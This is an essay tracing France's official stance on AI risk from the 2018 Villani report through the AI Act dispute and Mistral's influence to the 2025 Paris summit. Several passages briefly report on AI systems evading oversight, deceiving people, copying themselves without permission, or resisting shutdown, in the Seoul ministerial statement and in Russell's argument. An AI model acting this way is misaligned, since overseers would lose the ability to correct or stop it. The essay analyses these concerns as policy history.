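# France's official position on AI risk, from the Villani report of 2018 to the Paris summit of 2025 and after

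## 2017 to 2022: ethics, industry and independence, with existential risk set aside

France's official position on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is what its presidents and ministers have said, and the declarations they have signed, about how dangerous the technology is and what governments should do about it. That position has changed several times. In 2018 the adviser whose report prepared President Emmanuel Macron's AI strategy set aside human extinction as speculation. In 2023 and 2024 France signed international declarations on the safety of advanced AI while resisting European rules on large models. It hosted a world AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026.

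The questions are why France's position changed and how much of it stayed the same. There are three main possible explanations for the change: new evidence about what AI can do, the rise of Mistral AI (a French developer of large AI models, founded in 2023), and competition with the United States and China. Choosing between them requires care with dates, because doubting the danger is separate from opposing rules. A government can regulate even if it thinks the danger is remote, or refuse to regulate despite taking it seriously.

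Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Loss of control can occur without existential risk if the system is weak or the damage small. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Between 2017 and 2022, French advisers spoke more often of the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines surpass humans and come to dominate them. They tended to treat every question about very capable AI as a question about the singularity.

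Statements that the president or a minister makes in office commit the French state, as do declarations that France signs. Other official texts are only advisory. OPECST, the parliamentary office for scientific and technological assessment, is made up of deputies and senators who advise parliament, and its reports are not binding. A mission like the one the mathematician Cédric Villani led in 2017 and 2018 advises the prime minister, who can accept or reject its proposals. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, is closer to the government. According to its *2022 Activity Report*, it also gives legal advice to government and parliament and writes studies to improve public policy, but these studies are not binding either. Most of the evidence for 2017 to 2022 comes from advisory texts, so it is a better guide to what people around the government believed than to what the government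 had decided.

### Doubt before Macron

The first of these texts predates Macron's presidency by two months. On 14 March 2017 OPECST unanimously adopted a report by Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator. Their starting point was an open letter of January 2015, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which 700 researchers and entrepreneurs had signed. In the English summary of their report, *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the letter had "no scientific basis or serious argument" behind it. They blamed it for feeding irrational anxieties about AI.

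The verdict is harsh for a letter whose title announces a research agenda, since a complaint about missing proof would fit a prediction of doom better than a request for more study. The two rapporteurs were more careful about superintelligence. They did not count its arrival among the risks of the short or medium term, and they called the imminence that "several media figures" had prophesied "just a fantasy". They wrote only that the reality of the long-term threat was uncertain.

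None of the fifteen proposals was to investigate whether the existential threat was real. The first was to avoid excessive legal constraints on AI research, and to make any legal framework European or international. Others were for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, a charter for AI and robotics, a national institute to lead the ethical debate, European industrial champions and more basic research. The last was to be vigilant about "extravagant and alarmist" uses of the concept of AI.

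Both attitudes appeared in a French parliamentary text six years before Mistral was founded, but de Ganay and Gillot did not derive one from the other. They worried about the effect of law on research, and they thought ordinary risks such as bias and opaque algorithms were real enough to need work.

### What Villani's report contains

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Villani, a member of parliament, to prepare an AI strategy for France and Europe, in a mission that ran from September 2017 to March 2018. The team included a researcher from Inria (the national computer science institute), four staff of the French Digital Council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. The mission was not a risk assessment, and its six-part report reflects that.

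| Part | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economic policy and data | 18–59 |
| 2 | Research | 60–79 |
| 3 | Jobs and training | 80–99 |
| 4 | Ecology | 100–111 |
| 5 | Ethics | 112–131 |
| 6 | Inclusion and diversity | 132–148 |

The Villani report puts economic policy first and gives it about twice the space of ethics, though people often describe the report as ethics-focused. Villani wanted the state to concentrate on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. He wanted companies to pool data, with the state as a trusted third party and sometimes with a legal duty to open data of public interest. He proposed steering public purchasing, some €70 billion a year, towards European innovators, and creating "sandboxes" in which firms could test products under temporarily lighter rules. For research, he proposed setting up a network of interdisciplinary institutes, providing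 a supercomputer for AI and at least doubling early-career salaries.

However, length is a crude measure of seriousness, and concern about bias and fairness runs through the sixth part of the Villani report as well as the fifth. Olivier Ezratty, a technology consultant who reviewed the report at the time, found little substance in its industrial policy, although Villani's interim paper of December 2017 had put that policy first. The report could fairly be described as an industrial and research strategy with a detailed chapter on the ethics of algorithms.

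The common theme is independence. Villani (2018) wrote in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* that France and Europe could already be regarded in many respects as "cybercolonies", an image he borrowed from a 2013 report by Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly. He cited the education ministry's agreement with Microsoft and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from Palantir, an American firm with links to the CIA. He feared that countries leading in AI would capture most of the value and also control the systems other countries depend on. French officials use the term "technological sovereignty" for the ability of France or Europe to build and run key technology without depending on foreign companies or states.

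Villani briefly dismissed existential risk twice in his report, without arguing against the danger either time. In the ethics part, he set aside "purely speculative considerations" about AI's existential threats to humanity and turned to the everyday algorithms that order news feeds and influence access to jobs and credit. In the introduction, he listed "the myth of Singularity" with transhumanism (the movement to enhance humans by technology) among the narratives that new applications were encouraging.

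After the second remark, Villani added that some of the most prominent people in AI promoted these views, that Silicon Valley was still the centre of the field, and that California "still dominates in word and in thought". In this passage, the singularity appears as part of an American outlook that Europe was importing along with American software. So the wish for independence competed with existential risk for attention, and also gave French readers a reason to distrust the idea because it came from America.

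### Control over institutions

Villani's ethics proposals deal with harms that he could document in 2018. He began with the opacity of machine learning systems, which can give good results through millions of learned parameters even when nobody can explain a single decision. A person refused a loan deserves an explanation. Since nobody could certify such systems in advance, he wanted a body of public experts to audit them afterwards. The experts would act in court cases, in inquiries by independent authorities or at the request of the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsman.

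The experts could audit a system by testing its outputs, without reading the source code. To check a recruitment website for sex discrimination, they would submit a very large number of CVs from men and women with the same career paths, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The law could force the provider to open an interface for such tests. Villani also wanted state help for associations and journalists doing the same work, and more research on making models explainable.

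Villani's second proposal was a discrimination impact assessment, in which developers would examine the social effects of their own algorithms before deployment and correct them. He modelled it on European data protection law, which already required some organisations to assess how their processing of personal data would affect people's rights. He favoured self-assessment partly because it left manufacturers room to innovate.

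The third proposal addressed a gap in that law, which protects individuals through their personal data. An algorithm can harm a whole neighbourhood without identifying anyone in it, for instance by using aggregate statistics to direct more police patrols or fewer couriers there. Villani called for collective rights over data and, as a concrete step, proposed a class action for compensation, since the existing French procedure could only end an infringement.

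In the next chapter, "How Do We Stay in Control?", Villani began with banks predicting defaults rather than with loss of control in the sense defined above, which is familiar from later debates. He then moved on to courts, police forces, armies and immigration services that were starting to rely on predictions. One example is a system IBM designed for Australia's border service, which gave incoming passengers a terrorism risk profile.

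Predictive policing takes up much of the chapter. Villani distinguished software that maps likely crime locations from software that picks out likely offenders or victims, and he found problems with the whole approach. His main example was COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found in 2016 that it overestimated this risk twice as often for black prisoners as for white ones. Villani also described how such programs erode judges' discretion even if the law leaves it intact, because judges have to defend a decision to free a prisoner against the program's advice but not a decision to follow it. He wanted citizens to know their rights to an explanation and a remedy. He also wanted a procedure that always makes a person responsible, and a debate about which decisions machines should never make.

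Villani was more accommodating on lethal autonomous weapons. France had started the United Nations discussion of them in 2013, and he wanted it to keep leading on rules. He proposed a graded scale of autonomy and an observatory to watch for proliferation, because anyone with a grounding in AI could turn civilian components into weapons. But he wrote that France could promote regulation without preemptively giving up advanced capabilities or falling behind other states. The official position was that humans remain ultimately responsible for the use of force. He wrote that many experts considered full autonomy, comparable to a human's ability to adapt to any situation, a distant and very unlikely prospect.

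Villani explained what he meant by control when he presented his findings to parliament on 5 April 2018. According to the minutes, OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), he told members that people should not wake up in a future where technology dictates their actions. He expected this danger to come from people's habit of chaining themselves through lack of thought and of fighting each other with new weapons, rather than from a conscious AI that saw the destruction of humanity as a condition of its own well-being.

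He also justified his confidence by telling the session that his whole team and all the experts in Europe who worked on these subjects, including Yann LeCun, were convinced that the singularity was not the danger now and would not be for a long time. This overstated the agreement. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis led, already had researchers working on the safety of advanced AI, and Ezratty counted Hassabis among the leading figures at the government's own conference a week earlier. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook, one of the American companies whose influence Villani feared.

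Tsimpoukis, in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, examined the French press and social media from 2012 to 2022. The study found that digital companies and government narratives also had a marked influence on the wider French debate, alongside voices that diverged from them. If industry did contribute to French doubts in those years, the companies involved predated Mistral.

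### What Macron adopted

Macron announced France's official AI strategy on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France, at the event that launched Villani's advisory report. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research listed the president's priorities as research, the opening of data, and ethical and social questions. The state would spend €1.5 billion over the five-year presidential term, including nearly €400 million on calls for projects and innovation challenges. Villani told OPECST that an earlier plan had spread the same sum over about ten years. That plan, France IA, dated from the last months of François Hollande's presidency.

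According to Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*, the strategy also promised that public bodies would share new data sets for AI services and that regulations would let companies run trials in several industries. This was an early argument for lighter rules, and it concerned product testing. France was not yet debating how to regulate large general models.

Macron explained his reasons in an interview with *Wired* that week. In extracts published in Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018), he said AI could endanger democracy and "totally dismantle our national cohesion". He gave the example of medical records, which could transform care but which private companies could also abuse. He was "dead against" letting AI decide to kill, because somebody must be responsible for that decision. He also thought the large American platforms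 might become too big to govern.

Macron sought to counter distrust with openness. EPIC's *French President* (2018), a notice from an American privacy organisation, records his promise that the algorithms of the French state and of companies with public funding would be open and transparent. He also promised more "collective pressure" to make algorithms transparent, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold* (2018). His motive was partly practical, as he told Wired that people will reject the innovation if a government does not deal with bias from the start. Ethics in this sense served adoption, and Macron measured success by whether France became first in Europe in AI for mobility, defence, health and finance, and whether most of the public supported the change.

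He framed the whole interview in terms of competition. In the United States, he said, private companies were making "private choices that deal with collective values", and in China the data served a government "whose principles and values are not ours". EUobserver's *EU in race to set global artificial intelligence ethics standards* (2018) quotes both remarks. In 2019 the European affairs committee of the Sénat, the upper house, likewise described the two powers as competing for world technological domination and European policy as the response. Rivalry with the United States and China was the stated reason for French AI policy from the beginning, so on its own it is a poor explanation for anything that changed later.

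Macron also wanted an international body. Villani told OPECST that the president's speech had raised the idea of international work on AI ethics, which might borrow principles from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. France and Canada developed the idea into the Global Partnership on AI, which fifteen founding members launched in June 2020. Its first working groups dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, subjects that overlap heavily with those of Villani's report. The climate panel gives governments a standing scientific assessment of a contested danger, but France did not press for one on existential risk.

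### The Conseil d'État and the "fantasy" of the singularity

By 2022 the dismissal had hardened. The Conseil d'État prepared a study on AI in public services at the prime minister's request and adopted it in plenary assembly on 31 March 2022. One section of the study, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, is headed "Écarter le fantasme de la « singularité »" ("Setting aside the fantasy of the 'singularity'"). The study also uses the word "myth", as Villani had, and like him it presents the idea as a foreign one, widely accepted on the other side of the Atlantic.

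Unlike Villani, they gave reasons. They argued that believers in the singularity jump to an all-powerful machine without explaining the steps in between. They also argued that these believers assume a machine able to do something will want to do it, assume that intelligence alone would supply the physical means to act, and forget that humans can take precautions. They added that many writers, especially scientists, had rebutted the hypothesis, but they did not claim a scientific consensus.

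Some of these objections are serious, and the point about missing steps is a fair criticism of much popular writing. The point about wanting is weaker. Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a system needs no will of its own to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running. The study lists the book in its footnotes to that passage but does not address the argument.

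They also dismissed "alignment", the researchers' term for making an AI system pursue what people intend. They traced it to fantasy role-playing games, where a player's character may be anything from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil", and remarked that this fell somewhat short of Aristotle and Kant. That etymology is doubtful, and researchers use the word for an engineering problem that exists whether or not anyone believes in a singularity.

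The paper described AI systems as computer applications without the autonomy to break free of humans, which was defensible as a statement about 2022. It went further and called general AI, able to do all the tasks that usually fall to humans, science fiction for the present. The assembly voted eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could not have taken that evidence into account.

On control, they returned to Villani's 2018 position, writing that the risk is not that the machine takes power but that humans lose control of it by shirking their responsibilities. Yet people who hand over decisions one at a time, and let their skill at checking them fade, could lose control in the full sense, unable to correct or stop a system that never sought power. They made part of this argument when they warned that people readily approve whatever a machine proposes and that administrations should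 limit their dependence on it. But they applied the warning to public offices and did not ask what it would mean for far more capable systems.

They were less worried than Villani about mass surveillance. He had presented it as a danger of predictive systems, but they listed it, along with the manipulation of behaviour, among fears that recent progress had "largely exaggerated". They wanted to persuade hesitant administrations to use more AI, and believed that public distrust was holding back its use.

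They proposed seven principles for trustworthy public AI. The first was human primacy, which requires a human to supervise the system and answer for its errors. The next five were performance, fairness, transparency, environmental sustainability and safety (*sûreté*), which they defined in brackets as cybersecurity, meaning preventing attacks on AI systems and dealing with their consequences. The seventh was strategic autonomy, a concern Villani had raised four years earlier when he wrote of "cybercolonies".

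## 2023 and 2024: France signs the safety declarations and resists rules on large models

Nineteen months after the Conseil d'État adopted its study, France signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Less than three weeks later, it asked its European partners not to use the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, to impose binding duties on developers of foundation models. Developers train these models on broad data, and other firms adapt them to many uses.

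| Date | Safety declarations | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | | European Parliament votes for duties on foundation models |
| 1–2 November 2023 | France signs the Bletchley Declaration | |
| 18 November 2023 | | France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation |
| 8 December 2023 | | Negotiators agree on binding duties |
| 11 December 2023 | | Macron criticises the agreement |
| 2 February 2024 | | All member states, France included, endorse the text |
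| 21 May 2024 | France signs the Seoul Declaration | EU ministers adopt the law |
| 22 May 2024 | France signs the Seoul Ministerial Statement | |

### What France signed at Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They expected substantial risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

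The signatories did not mention extinction, and a catastrophe can kill many people without being permanent, so France had not endorsed the idea that AI poses an existential risk. It had, however, accepted alignment as a subject for governments. A year and a half earlier, the Conseil d'État had traced the word to role-playing games.

The declaration committed France to very little. The signatories resolved to identify shared risks, develop policies suited to them, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration let each country follow its own approach, recommended "pro-innovation" governance and mentioned codes of conduct favourably. Signing it was therefore consistent with opposing binding rules in the same month.

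On 2 November, a smaller group made up of France, nine other countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Mistral AI, went further and agreed that developers should have the risks of new models rigorously assessed before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) also records that governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their countries.

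Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, represented France. "Nobody really knows what the risks on the longer term might be," he told reporters, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*. That is more cautious than Villani's assurance to parliament in 2018 that the singularity would not be a danger for a long time. Le Maire still said that innovation must come before regulation, that Europe needed the conditions for a "European OpenAI", and that the technology should not be limited to a few companies in a few countries. He also defended inviting China, saying it would be a mistake to leave it out of so large a technological revolution.

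France offered to host the next summit. In a press release that Fox News quoted, Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, called international cooperation on security "a crucial issue for the years to come" and said it was natural for France to take over. Le Maire said in the same release that some developments and uses of AI posed security risks and cooperation was the best way to deal with them. South Korea held an intermediate summit first, in May 2024.

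The declaration that Macron and other leaders agreed to for the Seoul summit is milder than the Bletchley one and does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. In it, ten countries and the European Union call safety, innovation and inclusivity related goals and support efforts to create AI safety institutes (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

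Ministers from 27 countries, including France, used much stronger language the next day. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or through its "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Such evasion is close to loss of control in the full sense, and the ministers' statement is the clearest acknowledgement of that danger in any text France signed in these two years. The ministers planned to identify thresholds above which such risks would be severe, and to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds.

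### The dispute over foundation models

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it based legal duties on how a system was used, regardless of the underlying technology. A system for sorting job applications would carry heavier duties than a spam filter. Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and eleven other specialists explained in Le Monde how foundation models entered the text (*Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2023). The member states added "general-purpose" systems in November 2022, and the Parliament added duties for the developers of the underlying models in June 2023.

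France had encouraged the first of these additions. According to *Investing in safe and trustworthy AI* (2023), a paper from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, France was the first country to propose that the law cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

Under the Parliament's version, developers of foundation models would have to reduce risks and give other firms full documentation. Independent experts would test each model before it went on the market and regularly afterwards. Barrot called this position "excessive" and feared it would stop European companies from building rivals to ChatGPT, according to AI Business' *France*. By the autumn, negotiators were moving towards a compromise with stricter duties for only the most powerful models. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, they had already agreed on this tiered approach when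 the three governments turned against it. The Parliament's officials walked out of the talks over the change, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023).

On 18 November, the governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the underlying models. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division into tiers, and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

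The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and limits. It might give the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. They could follow after an observation period, but only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the breaches, and only after an impact assessment. The plan had no equivalent of the Parliament's independent tests, although France had endorsed external evaluation at Bletchley sixteen days earlier.

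Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn. That is fair about the tiers, but the three governments still wanted rules for general-purpose *systems*, as France had first proposed. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, gave the example of OpenAI, which would be bound by the law for ChatGPT, a system, but would regulate itself on GPT-4, the model behind it.

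Bengio and colleagues thought this put the burden on the wrong firms. A manufacturer or hospital supplier that builds on a foundation model cannot repair faults inside it, and even the model's designers do not fully understand how it works. If the law covers only the final product, the builder is responsible for those faults and the model's developer is not. Bengio and colleagues argued that this would hurt French industries such as aeronautics and car-making, whose success depends on reliable components. Their objection is strong because they accept the government's aim of helping French industry and dispute only which part of it the policy would help.

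Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other firms, which was what the Parliament was asking for. The two plans overlapped, and much of the dispute was about outside testing and penalties. Amnesty International also urged the three governments not to undermine the law, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023).

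The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept the tiers. The Council of the EU (2023) said the main additions to the original proposal included rules for high-impact general-purpose models that could cause systemic risk. All developers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

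The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The amount of computation is only a rough measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. In 2023, GPT-4 was probably above the threshold, and Mistral's published models were far below it.

The French side also obtained some concessions. Developers can use codes of practice to show that they comply, and those who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

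Three days later, in Toulouse, Macron attacked the deal. According to a long extract carried by Futu News, an investors' news service, he said Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, which was never a good idea. He complained that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models, and that France and Britain were both far behind the United States and China. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023), which quotes less of the speech, gives the impression that he rejected regulation altogether. ANSA (2024) reported that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, replied that the law would strengthen innovation and give companies legal certainty.

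Macron's reported objections were about who would bear the cost of rules, not whether the models were dangerous. In February 2024, France endorsed the EU's AI Act with the other 26 member states.

### Mistral and the charge of capture

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral AI in Paris in the spring of 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta. The company raised $113 million when it was four weeks old and had no product. That same week, on the day the European Parliament voted for its duties on foundation models, Mensch shared a stage with Macron at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Mensch asked the first question about AI, and Macron's answer lasted 16 minutes, according to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). Macron promised at the fair to "invest like crazy" in AI, Vanham and Gordon (2023) reported in *France President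 Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*. Their article quoted nothing from Macron on extinction to support its headline.

Mistral became known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. It published the first in September 2023. Investors valued the company at €2 billion by the end of that year, according to Choiseul France's *IA à la française* (2024), and at nearly €6 billion in June 2024, when it raised another €600 million.

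The charge that Mistral captured French policy centres on Cédric O, who was Macron's digital minister until 2022. Meyer reported that O was leading the company's lobbying and called him a cofounder, though he was in fact a founding adviser and shareholder. French press reports in December 2023 valued his stake at about €23 million and said he had initially paid €176 for it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told O publicly that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolio. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that the three governments had changed course under pressure from their AI companies, and DataEthics.eu's *How the EU Became World Champion in Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* attributed Macron's opposition to parts of the draft to Mistral's influence.

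The dates lend this some support. On 16 November 2023 the programmer Willison (2023) posted a statement by Mensch that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although criminals write malware in it. Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that on 17 November Macron warned against regulating technologies rather than their uses. The joint paper made the same distinction on 18 November. In Toulouse Macron then named Mistral as an example of "French genius", according to the Slovenian technology site Računalniške novice.

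Mistral had access, a well-connected shareholder and a position that the government shared almost word for word, but this does not establish that the position came from Mistral. The Commission had built the AI Act around uses of AI in 2021, two years before the company existed, and de Ganay and Gillot had put avoiding excessive legal constraints at the top of their list in 2017. French opposition to duties on model developers first appears in 2023, but there was little to oppose until the Parliament wrote those duties that year. Most likely, France already preferred lighter rules, and Mistral, as a company that would benefit from them, made the government more willing to risk the whole law to get them.

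Defenders of the French position also point out that Germany and Italy agreed. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe must regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to DailyAI. But Germany's agreement is weak support for the French position, because the German government was championing its own developer, Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch backed. Italy's agreement is stronger support, since it had no similarly prominent company to protect.

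In the joint paper, the three governments wanted one code for large and small providers rather than an exemption for small European firms. Their reason was still commercial, because they feared that customers would trust small providers less if only the large ones had to follow the code. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* and Brussels Signal both covered this argument.

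Mensch's comparison with C is harder to defend, because a programming language does nothing until someone writes a program in it, whereas a trained model already has capabilities its developer did not choose and may not know about. The ministers at Seoul recognised this six months later, when they named a model's own propensity to evade oversight as a possible severe risk. A model that tends to deceive people does so across many applications, and its developer is better placed than any customer to find out.

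Competition is a better argument for open-weight models. If anyone can run a capable model, European firms do not have to rent one from an American company, and outside researchers can inspect it. The drawback is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards.

The argument from independence weakened in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. Microsoft invested €15 million and began to sell Mistral's models through its cloud service. The investment was small compared with Mistral's other funding and gave Microsoft no control, but members of the European Parliament complained that they had made concessions for a European champion that was now a partner of an American giant. Mistral also did not release the weights of its new flagship model, Mistral Large.

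Like the French government, Mistral signed safety commitments. On 21 May 2024 it was one of 16 companies to accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies promised to assess their models throughout development and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", in the wording quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. They were to publish their safety frameworks before the summit in France. As written, the pledge is stricter than the model cards in the joint paper, but each company sets its own thresholds and no authority can enforce them.

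### The AI Commission and the French case for safety

In September 2023 the government set up an Artificial Intelligence Commission under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". Its members included Mensch and O, as well as Yann LeCun of Meta, whom Villani had cited in 2018 against the idea of a singularity. They sat in a personal capacity, and their March 2024 report represents a majority consensus, which the government was free to reject. Even so, Mensch and O, who both had a financial interest in Mistral, helped to write advice on how much public money should go to French AI.

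The first chapter of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) is titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". The commission wrote that, contrary to some people's "horror scenarios", "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". Few of those who worry about extinction had said that the systems of 2024 would cause it. The chapter's last two pages discuss whether to prepare for an AI smarter than humans. The systemic risk that the commission stressed in its summary was the concentration of AI in the hands of a few countries, companies or individuals.

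They did write of "losing control of our future", but they meant that France and Europe would come to depend on American and Chinese technology, as Villani had feared in 2018. They proposed public investment of €5 billion a year for five years, in total nearly 17 times the €1.5 billion of Macron's first strategy. They also wanted a €10 billion "France & AI" fund of private and public money, and a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France. Actual spending was much smaller. The French Ministry of Culture's *France 2030* lists €360 million for nine centres of AI research and training.

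Some of the recommendations are hard to explain by industry capture alone. The members asked for a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and decide how to audit them. They wanted France to build its own capacity to evaluate models, and they supported the AI Act's rule on disclosing training data, which European artists and publishers had demanded. The CSNP (2024), an advisory body made up mostly of members of parliament, had called in January for an international treaty on AI, modelled on the law of the sea or of airspace, and for an independent national authority.

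The most developed French argument for taking safety seriously came from the think tank Institut Montaigne in April 2023. Its paper treats AI safety as a matter of national security and compares AI to nuclear technology, because both have civilian and military uses. It also warns that nobody can reliably specify the goals of increasingly autonomous systems. The institute proposed €100 million of public money for a research programme on safe general-purpose AI, a database of incidents, and rules for dangerous general-purpose systems. It expected economic benefits because Europe, though unable to match American and Chinese spending, could lead in reliability, where France had experience from aircraft and nuclear plants.

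*AI*, a paper by Milo Rignell, said a few months later that Macron's announcements suggested a "laissez-faire strategy". The government had set aside €40 million for shared generative AI tools and was planning an international competition on general-purpose AI. Rignell wanted to turn this into a competition on *safe* general-purpose AI. He also credited the state with having already invested more than €100 million in trustworthy AI for critical systems. The government was therefore funding safety research, but more for the reliability of industrial systems than for the control of frontier models.

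After the Bletchley summit, the think tank Institut Montaigne could cite France's signature on the summit declaration. Its paper *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* noted that Britain and the United States had quickly begun to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, and called for a French authority that could do the same.

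## February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit

Paris hosted the next full summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French organisers had taken "safety" out of its name and left loss of control off its agenda. They had settled on the new name and direction by July 2024, so the events of January 2025 do not explain the change. That month, Donald Trump returned to the White House and announced Stargate, a plan for at least $500 billion of American AI infrastructure, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones.

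### From "safety" to "action"

Early in 2024 one of Macron's aides phoned Anne Bouverot and offered her an unpaid post as the president's special envoy, in charge of preparing the summit. She was then co-chair of the AI Commission and was finishing its report. Bouverot has a doctorate in AI but spent most of her career in telecommunications.

She explained the change of name in July on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the word "safety" tends to focus on risks and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". The new name included "action" because, after two summits, people needed to see that governments were not "just meeting to meet". She wanted technical standards and published results showing how each company measured up, rather than further voluntary commitments from AI companies. Her objection to voluntary commitments was fair in the case of the Seoul pledges,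 but somebody still has to decide which risks a standard should cover.

Bouverot recorded the podcast on the day a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted flights around the world. She said that chatbots were not critical systems of that kind, and that the use of AI in particular industries needed scrutiny instead. In the dispute over the AI Act, France had made the same distinction between models and their uses.

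South Korea had already dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name when it hosted the Seoul summit, as Pouget (2024) pointed out in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Pouget traced the French attitude to a suspicion that talk of extreme risk served to justify barriers to entry that would protect the leading American companies. The AI Commission had seen an example in an American executive order that required providers of computing power to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission saw this requirement as a way to slow foreign AI down and spy on it. Its reading is less convincing because the United States imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies too.

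The organisers divided the preparation into five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under the trust theme, which was led by Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 people took part in the working groups and nearly 100 countries were to attend, against 28 at Bletchley. Only seven countries belonged to all the main international initiatives on AI, and 119 belonged to none. That is probably the best argument for the wider agenda, since countries with no AI industry have more immediate worries than the behaviour of frontier models. For such countries Bouverot planned a foundation, half-funded by governments, that would share data and tools and support languages that AI developers neglect.

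### Bouverot and Macron on existential risk

Bouverot said of loss of control, in an interview before the summit, that "there's no evidence of that risk today". She thought Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment" after the release of ChatGPT, and that the discussion had since moved on without any help from France. Her introduction to the press kit promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". Banners in the Grand Palais, the summit venue, promoted "Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In 2022 the Conseil d'État had already called general AI science fiction.

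She acknowledged other dangers from AI. "We need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks," she said in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy*, and she added that people should also do everything to help AI develop well. After the summit, she warned in Context's *Q&A* that AI could quickly worsen the harm social media does to children.

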